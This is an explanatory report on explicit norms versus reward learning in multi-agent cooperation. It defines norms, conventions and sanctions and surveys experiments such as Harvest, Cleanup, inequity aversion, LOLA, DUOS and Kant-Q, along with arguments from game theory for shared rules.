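# Explicit Norms and Reward Learning in Multi-Agent Cooperation

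## What is a norm, and when does an agent represent one explicitly?

Research on multi-agent cooperation studies several AI agents that act in the same environment, each with its own goal. The agents may be delivery robots, self-driving cars from competing firms, or programs that trade on behalf of their users. Often each agent can gain by acting against the common good, although all of them would do better if all cooperated, which researchers call a social dilemma. Human groups resolve many social dilemmas by using norms, such as rules about whose turn it is or how much anyone may take. Artificial agents can instead learn from reward, a number that goes up when things go well for the agent. Experiments can test whether these agents cooperate better if they also represent the group's norms in some way, but the experiments are hard to interpret without definitions, because researchers use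 "norm" for quite different things.

### Norms, conventions and sanctions

A norm is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is permitted or required. A norm that forbids an action is called a prohibition, and one that requires an action is called an obligation. A sanction is a penalty or sign of disapproval that an agent receives for what it did, such as a fine or a honk from another driver.

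People's behaviour does not always reveal their norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives two examples in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but each would do so whatever the neighbours did, so the pattern does not come from a norm. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and later expect a favour back. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity among them, but the night-time repairs make sense only if they had a norm of reciprocity.

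A convention is one of several workable ways of coordinating, which each agent follows because the others do. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis started from coordination problems. Two people want to dine together and do not mind whether they meet at Luigi's or at Fabio's; each gets 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. On Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if

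- everyone conforms to it,
- everyone expects everyone else to conform,
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes,
- everyone wants full conformity, provided that at least all but one conform, and
- everyone would have wanted the same for some rival regularity, had people been following that one.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the group. A convention is arbitrary because an alternative would also work. For example, drivers could all keep left or all keep right. A convention can last without punishment because nobody gains by deviating alone.

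Social norms, in Bicchieri's sense, apply to situations where people gain by deviating. Her standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Someone who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other player does. A norm-follower ranks the outcomes differently: mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, then cooperating alone. With that ranking, the best reply is to do what the other player does, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and the worse outcome of mutual defection. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect. A norm-follower knows the rule and the situations it applies to, and prefers to follow it on condition that enough others follow it (an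 empirical expectation) and that enough others think she ought to and may sanction her if she doesn't (a normative expectation). If either expectation fails, she ranks the outcomes by the original payoffs.

The distinction between conventions and norms is not sharp. Driving on the correct side of the road, for example, is plausibly both. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people come to expect conformity and reproach those who don't conform. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, since rational agents could keep up a convention without anyone regarding it as a norm.

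Multi-agent research uses "norm" even more loosely. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) observes that the literature often uses "norm" and "convention" interchangeably where obligation and punishment are absent, and it does the same in its simulations of cars at a junction. It also cites a common test from James Kittock, by which a norm has emerged once at least 90% of agents choose the same action. Tooth-brushing would pass this test. So a paper reporting that norms emerged among learning agents is about conventions if the agents had nothing to gain by acting otherwise.

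Researchers also disagree on whether sanctions belong in the definition. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a newcomer can work out a community's hidden norm, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls a behaviour normative when a society-wide, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. Bicchieri allows for norms that nobody enforces, and anthropologists have described some, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) points out. For comparing artificial agents, it is better to keep the standard separate from the sanction, so that researchers can ask whether agents that know a norm would follow it without punishment.

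### Apples and a river

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from reward. Its policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does, starts out more or less random. The learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

When several agents learn or plan in the same world, researchers usually model it as a Markov game. At every step, the world is in some state and each agent picks an action. The state and the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward, which can differ from the others' rewards. In many versions, including the one in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent also sees only part of the state.

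Research in this area often uses one family of Markov games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes et al., 2018) uses two of them. In Harvest, agents collect apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain nearby and never grow back in an area picked bare. In Cleanup, apples stop appearing once there is too much waste, and some agent has to leave the apples to clear it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) combines elements of both in one world. Apples there regrow according to how many are left around them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. An agent in such a world is tempted to take the last apple in a patch and to let others do the cleaning. The second temptation is an instance of the free-rider problem, in which an agent benefits from others' work without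 contributing. There may also be a start-up problem, when so few agents clean that joining them is not worthwhile.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan treat a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. A prohibition lists some actions and a forbidden effect. In the orchard, for example, one prohibition bars an agent from stepping onto a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. If an agent has the cleaner's role and the river is more than 30% polluted, it must clean the river within 20 steps. An observer can check the prohibition after a single step, but can't tell whether a cleaner has broken the obligation until the deadline passes. Prohibitions and obligations are logically interchangeable, since a ban on an effect is a duty to avoid it, but a planner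 has to handle them differently.

### Four grades of explicitness

Suppose an agent walks up to a patch with one apple left and walks away without taking the apple. At least four kinds of mechanism could produce that restraint.

An agent could leave the last apple in a patch because of *reward alone*. It has stripped patches before, found nothing there later, and learned a policy of leaving one apple. The group has no role in this explanation. If the game changed so that bare patches recovered, further training would teach the agent to take the last apple.

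The norm could be *a penalty in the reward*. In NormGym the newcomer's reward is R = R_task − λω, where R_task is the reward from its own task, ω is 1 if the community sanctions it at that step and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The norm is in the code that computes ω. A learner that adjusts to R alone only receives a lower reward when it is sanctioned, and it would learn the same policy if a thorn bush around the last apple caused the same loss of reward. Agents of both these kinds are reward-only learners, meaning that their own numerical reward shapes their behaviour and they have no separate component for norms.

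A *norm classifier* is a learned model that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of an action. Vinitsky and colleagues gave one to each of their agents. The agents can punish each other by zapping them with a beam, and every agent has access to the record of who zapped whom and in what circumstances. Being in range and not zapping counts as approval. The classifier learns from these records to label behaviour, including behaviour the agent has only watched, but it gives no reason for the label. Unlike a penalty, it can be applied to an act before anyone commits it.

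The most explicit grade is *a stated rule* that the agent can express and apply, in either a formal or a natural language. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents hold candidate rules in first-order logic, assign each a probability, and plan around the ones they believe. Language-model agents, which choose actions by prompting a large language model, can do something similar in English. In NormGym, newcomers write down at every step what they think the norm is and how confident they are, and they carry the final version into new situations. One agent can pass a sentence like "leave one apple in every patch" to another without retraining, and a person can read it and notice if it is wrong.

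An explicit norm representation is a component, separate from the policy, that determines whether an action complies with a norm and that the agent uses when it acts. Classifiers and stated rules both qualify. Whether a representation is explicit is a matter of degree, however. A large network trained only on reward may well contain an internal pattern that tracks "the others would object to this" and influences its choices, even if nobody has located it. Leibo and colleagues include this possibility in their theory. They model the agent as a single network that predicts what comes next from its memories, including memories of who met with disapproval, and that classifies behavior implicitly while choosing an action. Calling an agent a reward-only learner therefore describes how it was built and trained, but doesn't establish what its weights contain.

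Applying an explicit norm can also rely on implicit processing. A language model with the apple rule in its prompt must still determine what counts as a patch, and it does so with the same opaque network it uses for everything else.

Psychologists have the same trouble with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists several proposals still under consideration: that people store norms as sentence-like rules, that they store them as models for guiding skilled action, that the brain's own reinforcement-learning system holds them implicitly as maps of where rewards lie, and that some norms arise from repeated interaction and are not stored in any individual mind. Some norms are also hard to put into words. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. People mostly agree on who is standing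 too close but give different answers when asked for the correct distance. Leibo and colleagues call such norms implicit, and call norms with a standard wording, such as laws and proverbs, explicit. Their distinction applies to norms, whereas the four grades apply to agents, so a classifier could represent conversational distance explicitly even if no one could put the norm into words.

### Knowing, wanting and being punished

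An agent that leaves the last apple may know the norm, may be motivated to follow it, and may face a sanction for breaking it. These are separate facts, but experiments often change them together.

Bicchieri stresses that people can know a norm without following it. I may know the rule of equal shares, expect you to follow it and believe that you expect the same of me, and still cut myself the bigger slice of cake when nobody is looking. People who do comply may do so for the norm's own sake or as a means to something else, usually avoiding trouble. In an influential model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, one mental mechanism detects a norm and infers its content, while another stores it and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't.

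Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build the separation into their mathematics. Each agent has a belief about which norms hold and, independently, a cost that it attaches to violating each one. With a single norm, the value of an action that breaks it comes to

R′ = R − p × C

where R is the ordinary reward, p the probability the agent gives to the norm being in force, and C its own cost of violation. (The agents in the experiments take a shortcut: they comply with any norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, or with a sample drawn from their beliefs.) Some invented numbers show what the formula does. Let the last apple be worth 1 and ignore future harvests. An agent with p = 0.9 and C = 2 expects to lose 1.8 by taking the apple, so it leaves it. With p = 0.3 and the same C the loss is only 0.6, and the agent takes the apple out of ignorance. With p = 0.9 and C = 0.5 the loss is 0.45. This agent takes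 the apple too, knowing perfectly well what the norm is. Now give it a one-in-two chance of a zap that costs 2. The expected loss rises to 1.45 and it leaves the apple alone, though its knowledge and its motive are exactly as before.

To measure the effect of the knowledge, an experiment should therefore vary p and hold everything else fixed. Many natural comparisons don't do this. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues' agents differ from reward-only learners in having both a classifier and a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes, which may well lead to more punishment in the orchard. If a group of these agents ends up with more apples than a group of reward-only learners, the classifier, the motive or the extra punishment could be the reason. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the agent to see which ones matter.

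A control in NormGym comes close to isolating the effect of representing a norm explicitly. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a single violation in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to discover the hidden norm itself, and in 90.7% when it was told the norm. The model, task and penalties were the same, so most of the failures must have come from not knowing the norm rather than from failing to follow it. However, the uninformed model was also acting on a written statement of the norm, often a mistaken one. The control therefore measures the benefit of having a correct rule instead of a guess. It does not show how an agent with a rule would compare with one that cannot represent rules.

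### What it means to cooperate better

The most common measure is total reward, the number of apples the whole group eats, which Hughes and colleagues call the collective return. It can be high even when one agent eats nearly all the apples while another cleans the river. Hughes and colleagues measured equality separately, presumably for this or a similar reason. Total reward also depends on when the counting stops. If the game is about to end, the group gets the highest total by eating every apple left. Sustainability, meaning whether there are still apples and a clean river late in the game, is a separate measure that sometimes conflicts with total reward.

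Compliance is how often agents follow the norm, which can differ from how often they complete their tasks. In NormGym, a planner with no information about the norm completed 100% of its tasks but scored 0% on joint success, which requires completing a task with no violations, because Li and colleagues designed every test episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success is also a strict measure, since one violation counts the same as ten. High compliance doesn't necessarily mean that the group is well off, because some groups enforce arbitrary norms, whose content helps nobody directly.

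Learning speed matters because experience can be hard to get. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their rule-inferring agents need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. But their agents are given a ready-made language of possible rules, a reasonably accurate model of the world, and a full view of what everyone does.

Finally, agents may have to cooperate with partners they have never met. A group that trains together can settle into habits that work only among its own members, and its total reward will not reveal this. Researchers usually address this by placing a newcomer, the agent that must learn the norms, among background agents that already follow them. NormGym does this and records both the newcomer's success and community welfare, the average total reward of the other agents. Its background agents follow fixed scripts and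 never adapt to the newcomer, so the scores measure how well one agent fits into a working community, not whether a group of such agents could have built one.

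## How well do agents cooperate when they learn from reward alone?

Agents that learn from reward don't need anyone to write rules for them or foresee every situation where a rule would matter, and they keep adjusting when the world changes. They can even learn restraint. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a single agent in an apple orchard like the one in Harvest learned by trial and error to harvest at a pace the orchard could sustain, and came close to the best possible policy.

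Selfish agents can also cooperate, at least in theory, if they meet repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can use tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. If the other player cares enough about future rounds, their best response is to cooperate. This works without either player representing a norm. But mutual defection is also stable, and a learning algorithm may end up there instead.

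### Free-riding and starting up

A public goods game illustrates the free-rider problem. Four players hold 10 units each, and each player either puts its units into a common pot or keeps them. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all four players, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player ends with 16, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If three contribute, the pot grows from 30 to 48 and each player gets 12, but the free rider also keeps its own 10, for a total of 22.

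Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, give the general formula. With n players, c units each and a multiplier f, contributing changes a player's own payoff by

c × (f/n − 1)

which here is 10 × (0.4 − 1) = −6. The loss is the same whatever the others do. It exists whenever f is smaller than n, although the group gains from contributions whenever f is greater than 1. An agent that tries both options a few hundred times will therefore learn to keep its units, and four such agents end up with 10 each instead of 16. Orzan and colleagues also let agents observe f only with some noise. The agents then cooperated less even in games where f was so high that contributing was in each agent's own interest.

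The start-up problem can arise even when nobody is tempted to free-ride. Suppose four agents can clean a river in the morning or in the evening, but the river only gets clean if all four work the same shift. Each agent loses 2 by working a shift and gains 10 if the river gets clean. If all four work the same shift, whether that is morning or evening, each earns 8. If they split evenly between shifts, each loses 2. Once all four work the same shift, nobody gains by staying at home, because the river would then stay dirty.

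The agents now begin by choosing morning, evening or staying at home with equal probability. An agent that turns up finds the other three on its shift once in 27 tries on average, so turning up is worth 10/27 − 2, or about −1.6, and the agents soon learn to stay at home. The morning shift is worthwhile only if each of the others chooses it with a probability above roughly 58%. Even agents that always turn up lose an average of 0.75 each if they pick the shift by tossing a coin. They need some way to settle on one of the two shifts, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection.

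Real learners also run into this problem. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents on a repeated Stag Hunt. In this game, hunting stag gives the highest reward if both players do it, while hunting hare gives a smaller but safe reward. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, and each learned from its own reward. In nine out of ten runs, both ended up hunting hare.

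### The first experiments with deep learning

Until 2017, most research on social dilemmas used games with one button for cooperating and another for defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted to study agents that also have to learn how to cooperate or defect, which may take many steps. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones. Let R be an agent's long-run payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T when it defects against a cooperator and S when it cooperates with a defector. The game is a dilemma if

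- R > P and R > S,
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, and
- T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both.

The two games were Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. Each agent used its own neural network to estimate the long-term reward from each action, and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

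Whether these agents cooperated depended on the environment. In Gathering they mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, and fired often when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack they hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was large. The size of the network mattered too, and in opposite directions. Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is the hard skill, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is coordinating the hunt. More patient agents defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival only pays off later. So neither more capacity nor more foresight reliably produced cooperation. (The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, tiny even for the time, so the thresholds say little about current systems.)

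Perolat and colleagues then moved from two agents to twelve, in the same kind of orchard that a single agent had managed well. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became efficient pickers and stripped the orchard early in each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they were acting at random. The total began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

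This recovery seems to have come more from agents removing one another than from restraint. The agents could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, and they learned to use it more and more, which left fewer agents picking at any one time. With the beam disabled, the harvest was much less sustainable. In a variant where only one of the twelve agents could fire, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The agents eventually did well on total reward, but an observer would hardly call their behavior cooperation.

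Learning stalls in groups partly because every agent's environment keeps changing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that whenever one agent improves its policy, the others experience this as a change in how the world works. Learning also stalls because an agent that takes an apple is rewarded immediately, while the damage comes later and falls on everyone.

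### Conventions without norms

Reward learning does much better where agents have little to gain by deviating. In *Emergence of Norms through Social Learning* (2007), Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau had agents meet in changing pairs and play a simple game with several equally good solutions, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. The agents learned only from their own payoffs. A whole population can settle on one solution, a convention in this report's terms, even though no agent represents a rule or observes any encounters but its own. Each meeting makes the more common choice slightly more rewarding, so more agents come to choose it.

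A convention can also settle a mild conflict of interest. In the game of Chicken, each player prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but both going straight is a disaster. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained ten pairs of language-model agents on this game. In every run, one agent ended up always swerving and the other always going straight, though the roles differed from run to run. The swerving agent earned about 1 per round and the other about 3. The pattern is stable and avoids crashes, but conventions that emerge this way aren't necessarily fair.

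Conventions don't solve the public goods game, where contributing costs a player 6 units even when everyone else contributes. Researchers have therefore tried to repair reward learning itself, by changing either the reward or the way agents learn from it. (Norm classifiers and enforceable contracts are alternatives that add something beyond reward.)

### Rewards that depend on what others get

Hughes and colleagues adapted an idea from behavioural economics, inequity aversion, to Markov games. Their agent i learns from

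u_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where r_i is its ordinary reward, N the number of agents, and the sums run over all other agents j. Each e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards in which older rewards count for less. Without it, an agent would look rich in the instant it ate an apple and poor a moment later. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, which they compare to guilt.

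In the public goods game, the same penalties can make contributing the better choice when everyone else contributes. A lone free rider gets 22, 10 more than each contributor, so guilt subtracts 10β. Contributing gives 16, which is better if β is above 0.6. But if nobody else contributes, a contributor gets 4 while the others get 14, and envy makes contributing even less attractive. Mutual free-riding therefore remains stable, and the remaining problem is how to get cooperation started, much as it is for Bicchieri's norm-followers.

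In the experiments, the guilt and envy penalties worked in different games. In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group collected far more apples than ordinary learners. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, envy had the larger effect, and one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the orchard alive by fining agents that picked too much. Each fine took 1 from the envious agent's reward and 50 from the target's, and the fines destroyed a huge part of what the group had earned.

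Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because a greedy agent receives the penalty at once, while the damage to the orchard takes hundreds of steps to show. The main weakness is that guilty agents are easy to exploit. In Cleanup they succeeded only when they made up most of the group, since a selfish agent can leave the cleaning to them.

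### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Opponent shaping leaves the reward alone and changes the learning rule. ("Opponent" here means any other agent.) An ordinary or "naive" learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its own reward if the partner's policy stayed as it is. But the partner is learning as well, and what it learns depends on how the agent treats it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, built this into the update. Write θ1 and θ2 for the numbers that define the two policies, and V1 and V2 for the long-run rewards they lead to. A naive learner changes θ1 by

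δ ∇₁V1

that is, by a small step δ in the direction in which V1 rises fastest. LOLA adds a second term:

δη (∇₂V1)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V2

It comes from three steps:

1. Predict the partner's next update, assuming that the partner is a naive learner with step size η.
2. Work out how a small change in θ1 would alter that update. This is the factor ∇₁∇₂V2.
3. Weight each such alteration by how much agent 1 would gain from it, which is ∇₂V1, and move θ1 accordingly.

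Suppose agent 1 is slightly more likely to cooperate after the partner has cooperated. The partner then earns more by cooperating, so its next update makes it cooperate more, and agent 1 benefits. The extra term pushes agent 1 further towards cooperating after the partner cooperates and defecting after it defects.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of the LOLA agents' play as tit-for-tat, against 21% for naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, they got −1.28 and −1.54, both better than the average for two naive learners. In the Coin Game, a small grid world, an agent earns a point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses two points if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took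 coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

LOLA's prediction is also wrong whenever the partner is not naive. When two LOLA agents interact, each assumes that it is shaping a partner who isn't shaping it. *COLA* (2022) aims to remove this inconsistency. Later methods such as M-FOS (2022) drop the equation and learn how to shape by trial and error over many episodes, while the partner keeps learning.

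Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a language model agent, the shaper, to influence how its partner learns. The shaper plays five episodes of 20 rounds against a naive learner. The naive learner updates after every episode and the shaper only after all five, so the shaper's reward reflects how the partner changed. In Stag Hunt this solved the start-up problem, and every run ended with both agents hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, where two naive learners would have got 1 each. When they changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, all runs ended in cooperation. So shaping is a way to get the outcome the shaper is rewarded for, which may not be cooperation.

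Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, against a varied set of co-players. The agents learned to adapt to a partner within a single episode, which made them vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner gives them just enough reason to cooperate while keeping most of the gain. Because each agent could pressure the other this way, they learned to cooperate without any built-in assumptions about how a partner learns.

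*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer search to find the learning rule. In the paper's system, DUOS, one network takes the moves and the agent's own rewards from the last match and outputs changes to the agent's policy for the next match. In training, 40% of the agent's partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Lee and colleagues later added opponents trained to exploit the agent.

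Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in 99.8% towards the end. Against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16% of the final rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 93%. To check that DUOS was shaping the naive learner, Lee and colleagues reran the matches with DUOS fixed to its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation must have come from the way DUOS kept changing its policy.

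Whenever DUOS met a copy of itself in training, Lee and colleagues credited both with the average of their two scores. This removes any gain from exploiting the copy, so the good result between copies is weaker evidence that selfish learners find cooperation by themselves. In the Coin Game, the search only rediscovered an ordinary learning rule, and no shaping appeared.

### What if everyone did this?

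Kant-Q changes the learning rule in a different way. Its name refers to Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act the same way. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, start from Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how much long-run reward it expects from each action in each state. A Kant-Q agent's table instead holds the reward it expects if *everyone* takes that action. After each step the agent receives one bit of information, which is 1 if all agents happened to act alike and 0 otherwise. If the bit is 1, it updates its estimate for state s and common action a:

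Q(s, a) ← (1 − k) × Q(s, a) + k × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here k is a step size, r the reward just received, γ the weight on the future, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the common actions a′. If the bit is 0, the table does not change. In the public goods game, the table would come to hold 16 for contributing and 10 for keeping, if each game counts separately. It would not include the 22 that a lone free rider earns, because that player acts differently from everyone else.

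This also removes the moving target. When all agents act alike, the group behaves like one agent with one action, so proofs about single-agent Q-learning carry over. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that every symmetric Markov game, one whose agents are interchangeable, has a best common policy. They also prove that if every entry in the agents' tables gets enough updates, all the tables converge to the same values, and that acting on those values gives this policy. For a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, no other combination of fixed actions makes one agent better off without making another worse off.

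However, the agents are only sure to settle on the same behaviour if one common action is strictly best in each state. In the river example, morning and evening are equally good, so the agents' estimates of which is better could keep changing, with some turning up in the morning and others in the evening. Kant-Q therefore deals with free-riding but doesn't guarantee a solution to the start-up problem.

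Agents that explore independently also rarely act alike. In a simulated fishery, each agent chose one of eight catch sizes per month, picking at random half of the time. If no agent currently favours a given catch, the chance that five agents all try it at once is (1/16)⁵, about one in a million. Five Kant-Q agents exploring independently emptied the lake after about five months on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore give all agents the same random seed, so that they try the same action at every step of training. With a shared seed, groups of up to 200 agents learned to take 10 tons each from a full lake. The lake lasted the full 12 months, and each agent caught 120 tons. Ordinary Q-learners emptied it in the first month and caught 20 tons each.

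Kant-Q agents don't detect or punish an agent that doesn't follow the method. If three trained Kant-Q agents met a free rider in the public goods game, they would keep contributing and get 12 each, while the free rider got 22. If the free rider is there from the beginning, they never learn what they would get if everyone contributed, and their choice depends on the random numbers they started with. The method also needs everyone to do the same thing at the same time, so it can't produce the division of labour in Cleanup, where two agents cleaned while the others picked.

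### Meeting new partners

The repairs differ in how much an agent must find out about the others, and in whom it has to deal with.

| Method | Described by | Information about the others | Partners in the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequity aversion | Hughes and colleagues | Everyone's recent rewards, at every step | The group it trained with |
| LOLA | Foerster and colleagues | Payoffs, learning rule, and policy parameters or an estimate of them | LOLA agents, naive learners and older algorithms, all learning as they play |
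| Language-model shaper | Garcia Segura and colleagues | The payoff table and past moves | The naive learner it trained with |
| Sequence models | Weis and colleagues | No built-in model of how partners learn | A varied set of co-players in training |
| DUOS | Lee and colleagues | Past moves | Naive learners, copies from separate training runs, rival methods |
| Kant-Q | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Whether all acted alike, and a shared seed for larger groups | Other Kant-Q agents |

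Du and colleagues list cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the main open challenges. An agent has to reciprocate with partners that are willing to cooperate, resist those that would exploit it, and adapt to conventions it hasn't encountered before. They think this requires training with sufficiently diverse partners.

The best evidence comes from DUOS. Copies from separate training runs cooperated with each other about as well as identical ones, so they had not just memorised each other's habits. DUOS also had the highest average score of the four methods that played all five games in Lee and colleagues' tournament. But it did less well where partners had settled on a different pattern. In Chicken, two older shaping methods always went straight and DUOS, which had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, did not yield, so they mostly crashed. In Stag Hunt, DUOS outscored every partner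 by hunting hare, but it finished fifth because the other methods coordinated on stag. All of these games have only two players, and Lee and colleagues leave Harvest and Cleanup to future work.

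## What are the arguments for giving agents explicit norms?

When DUOS played Chicken against two older shaping methods, both sides mostly went straight and crashed, because they had no shared way to decide who should yield. People who favour explicit norms argue that a shared rule would settle such questions. They also argue that agents can tell each other rules, that people can inspect a rule and object to it, and that an agent can know a norm without its goals changing.

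### Agreeing on what to punish

The argument from coordination starts with the folk theorem, which applies to games that the same players repeat without a known end. According to the theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future and each receives a higher average payoff than the worst the others could force on it. In an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone.

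Patience makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine which cooperative arrangement a group will follow. In the four-player public goods game, a player can always get at least 10 by keeping its units. If everyone contributes, each player gets 16. If one player is exempt, that player gets 22 and the others get 12. Either arrangement can last among sufficiently patient players. Suppose everyone stops contributing for good as soon as anyone departs from the arrangement. When all four are meant to contribute, a player that keeps its units gains 6 once and then loses 6 in every later round, so it contributes if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. When one player is exempt, a contributor that stops gains 6 once but loses only 2 in every later round, so it must value each round at least three quarters as much as the one before to keep contributing. Any of the four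 could be the exempt player, and in many other arrangements the players take turns.

A signal that everyone can see may settle this. In a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each player receives a recommendation and does best to follow it if the others follow theirs. The four river cleaners, who lost about 1.6 each time they turned up for a random shift, could agree to watch a coin, with heads for morning and tails for evening, and each would then earn 8. The language-model agents that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on Chicken settled into fixed roles, one earning about 1 per round and the other about 3. Tossing a coin before every round to decide who swerves would give both about 2 on average. A rule such as "the agent on the right goes first" can coordinate agents without a coin, provided everyone uses it.

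The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast extended this reasoning to punishment in a 2012 model. They examine how to get ordinary, self-interested agents to punish, and to punish the same things, since people avoid acts that others reliably punish. Most theories of norms focus instead on how to get agents to comply. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) use the model to think about how AI agents could fit into democracies. Punishment in their sense includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business with someone.

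In the public goods game, disagreement about what counts as a violation can stop fines from deterring free-riding. Suppose each player can fine any other player 2.5 after each round. A free rider among three contributors gets 22 before fines, compared with 16 if it had contributed. Fines from all three reduce its payoff to 14.5, so it would have done better to contribute. Fines from only two leave it with 17, so it still gains by free-riding. This can happen even if all three are equally willing to punish violations, because one of them may think a player is allowed to skip a round after contributing twice in a row. More generally, if each of the three regards the act as a violation with probability q, the expected total fine is 7.5 × q, which exceeds the gain of 6 only if q is above 80%.

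A player that fines another usually loses something too. If it expects the others not to fine, it has little reason to accept that loss, since one fine of 2.5 deters nobody. Punishment is therefore also hard to get started. Behavioural scientists have not settled why people punish despite the loss. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, groups may punish those who fail to punish, or, as Hadfield and Weingast suggest, punishers may be signalling that they still support the group's order.

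The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Repeated play allows many stable arrangements, and agents that expect different ones fail to cooperate.
2. Where an agent could gain by breaking an arrangement, the arrangement often survives only because several others would punish the agent.
3. Their punishment deters it only if enough of them class the same acts as violations.
4. The agents therefore need a common source that sorts acts into violations and permitted acts, and each must expect the others to follow it.

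Hadfield and her co-authors call such a source a classification institution. It may be a court, a legislature or a council of elders. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield (2025) says that an institution has authority only because everyone knows that everyone else will look to it when deciding what to punish.

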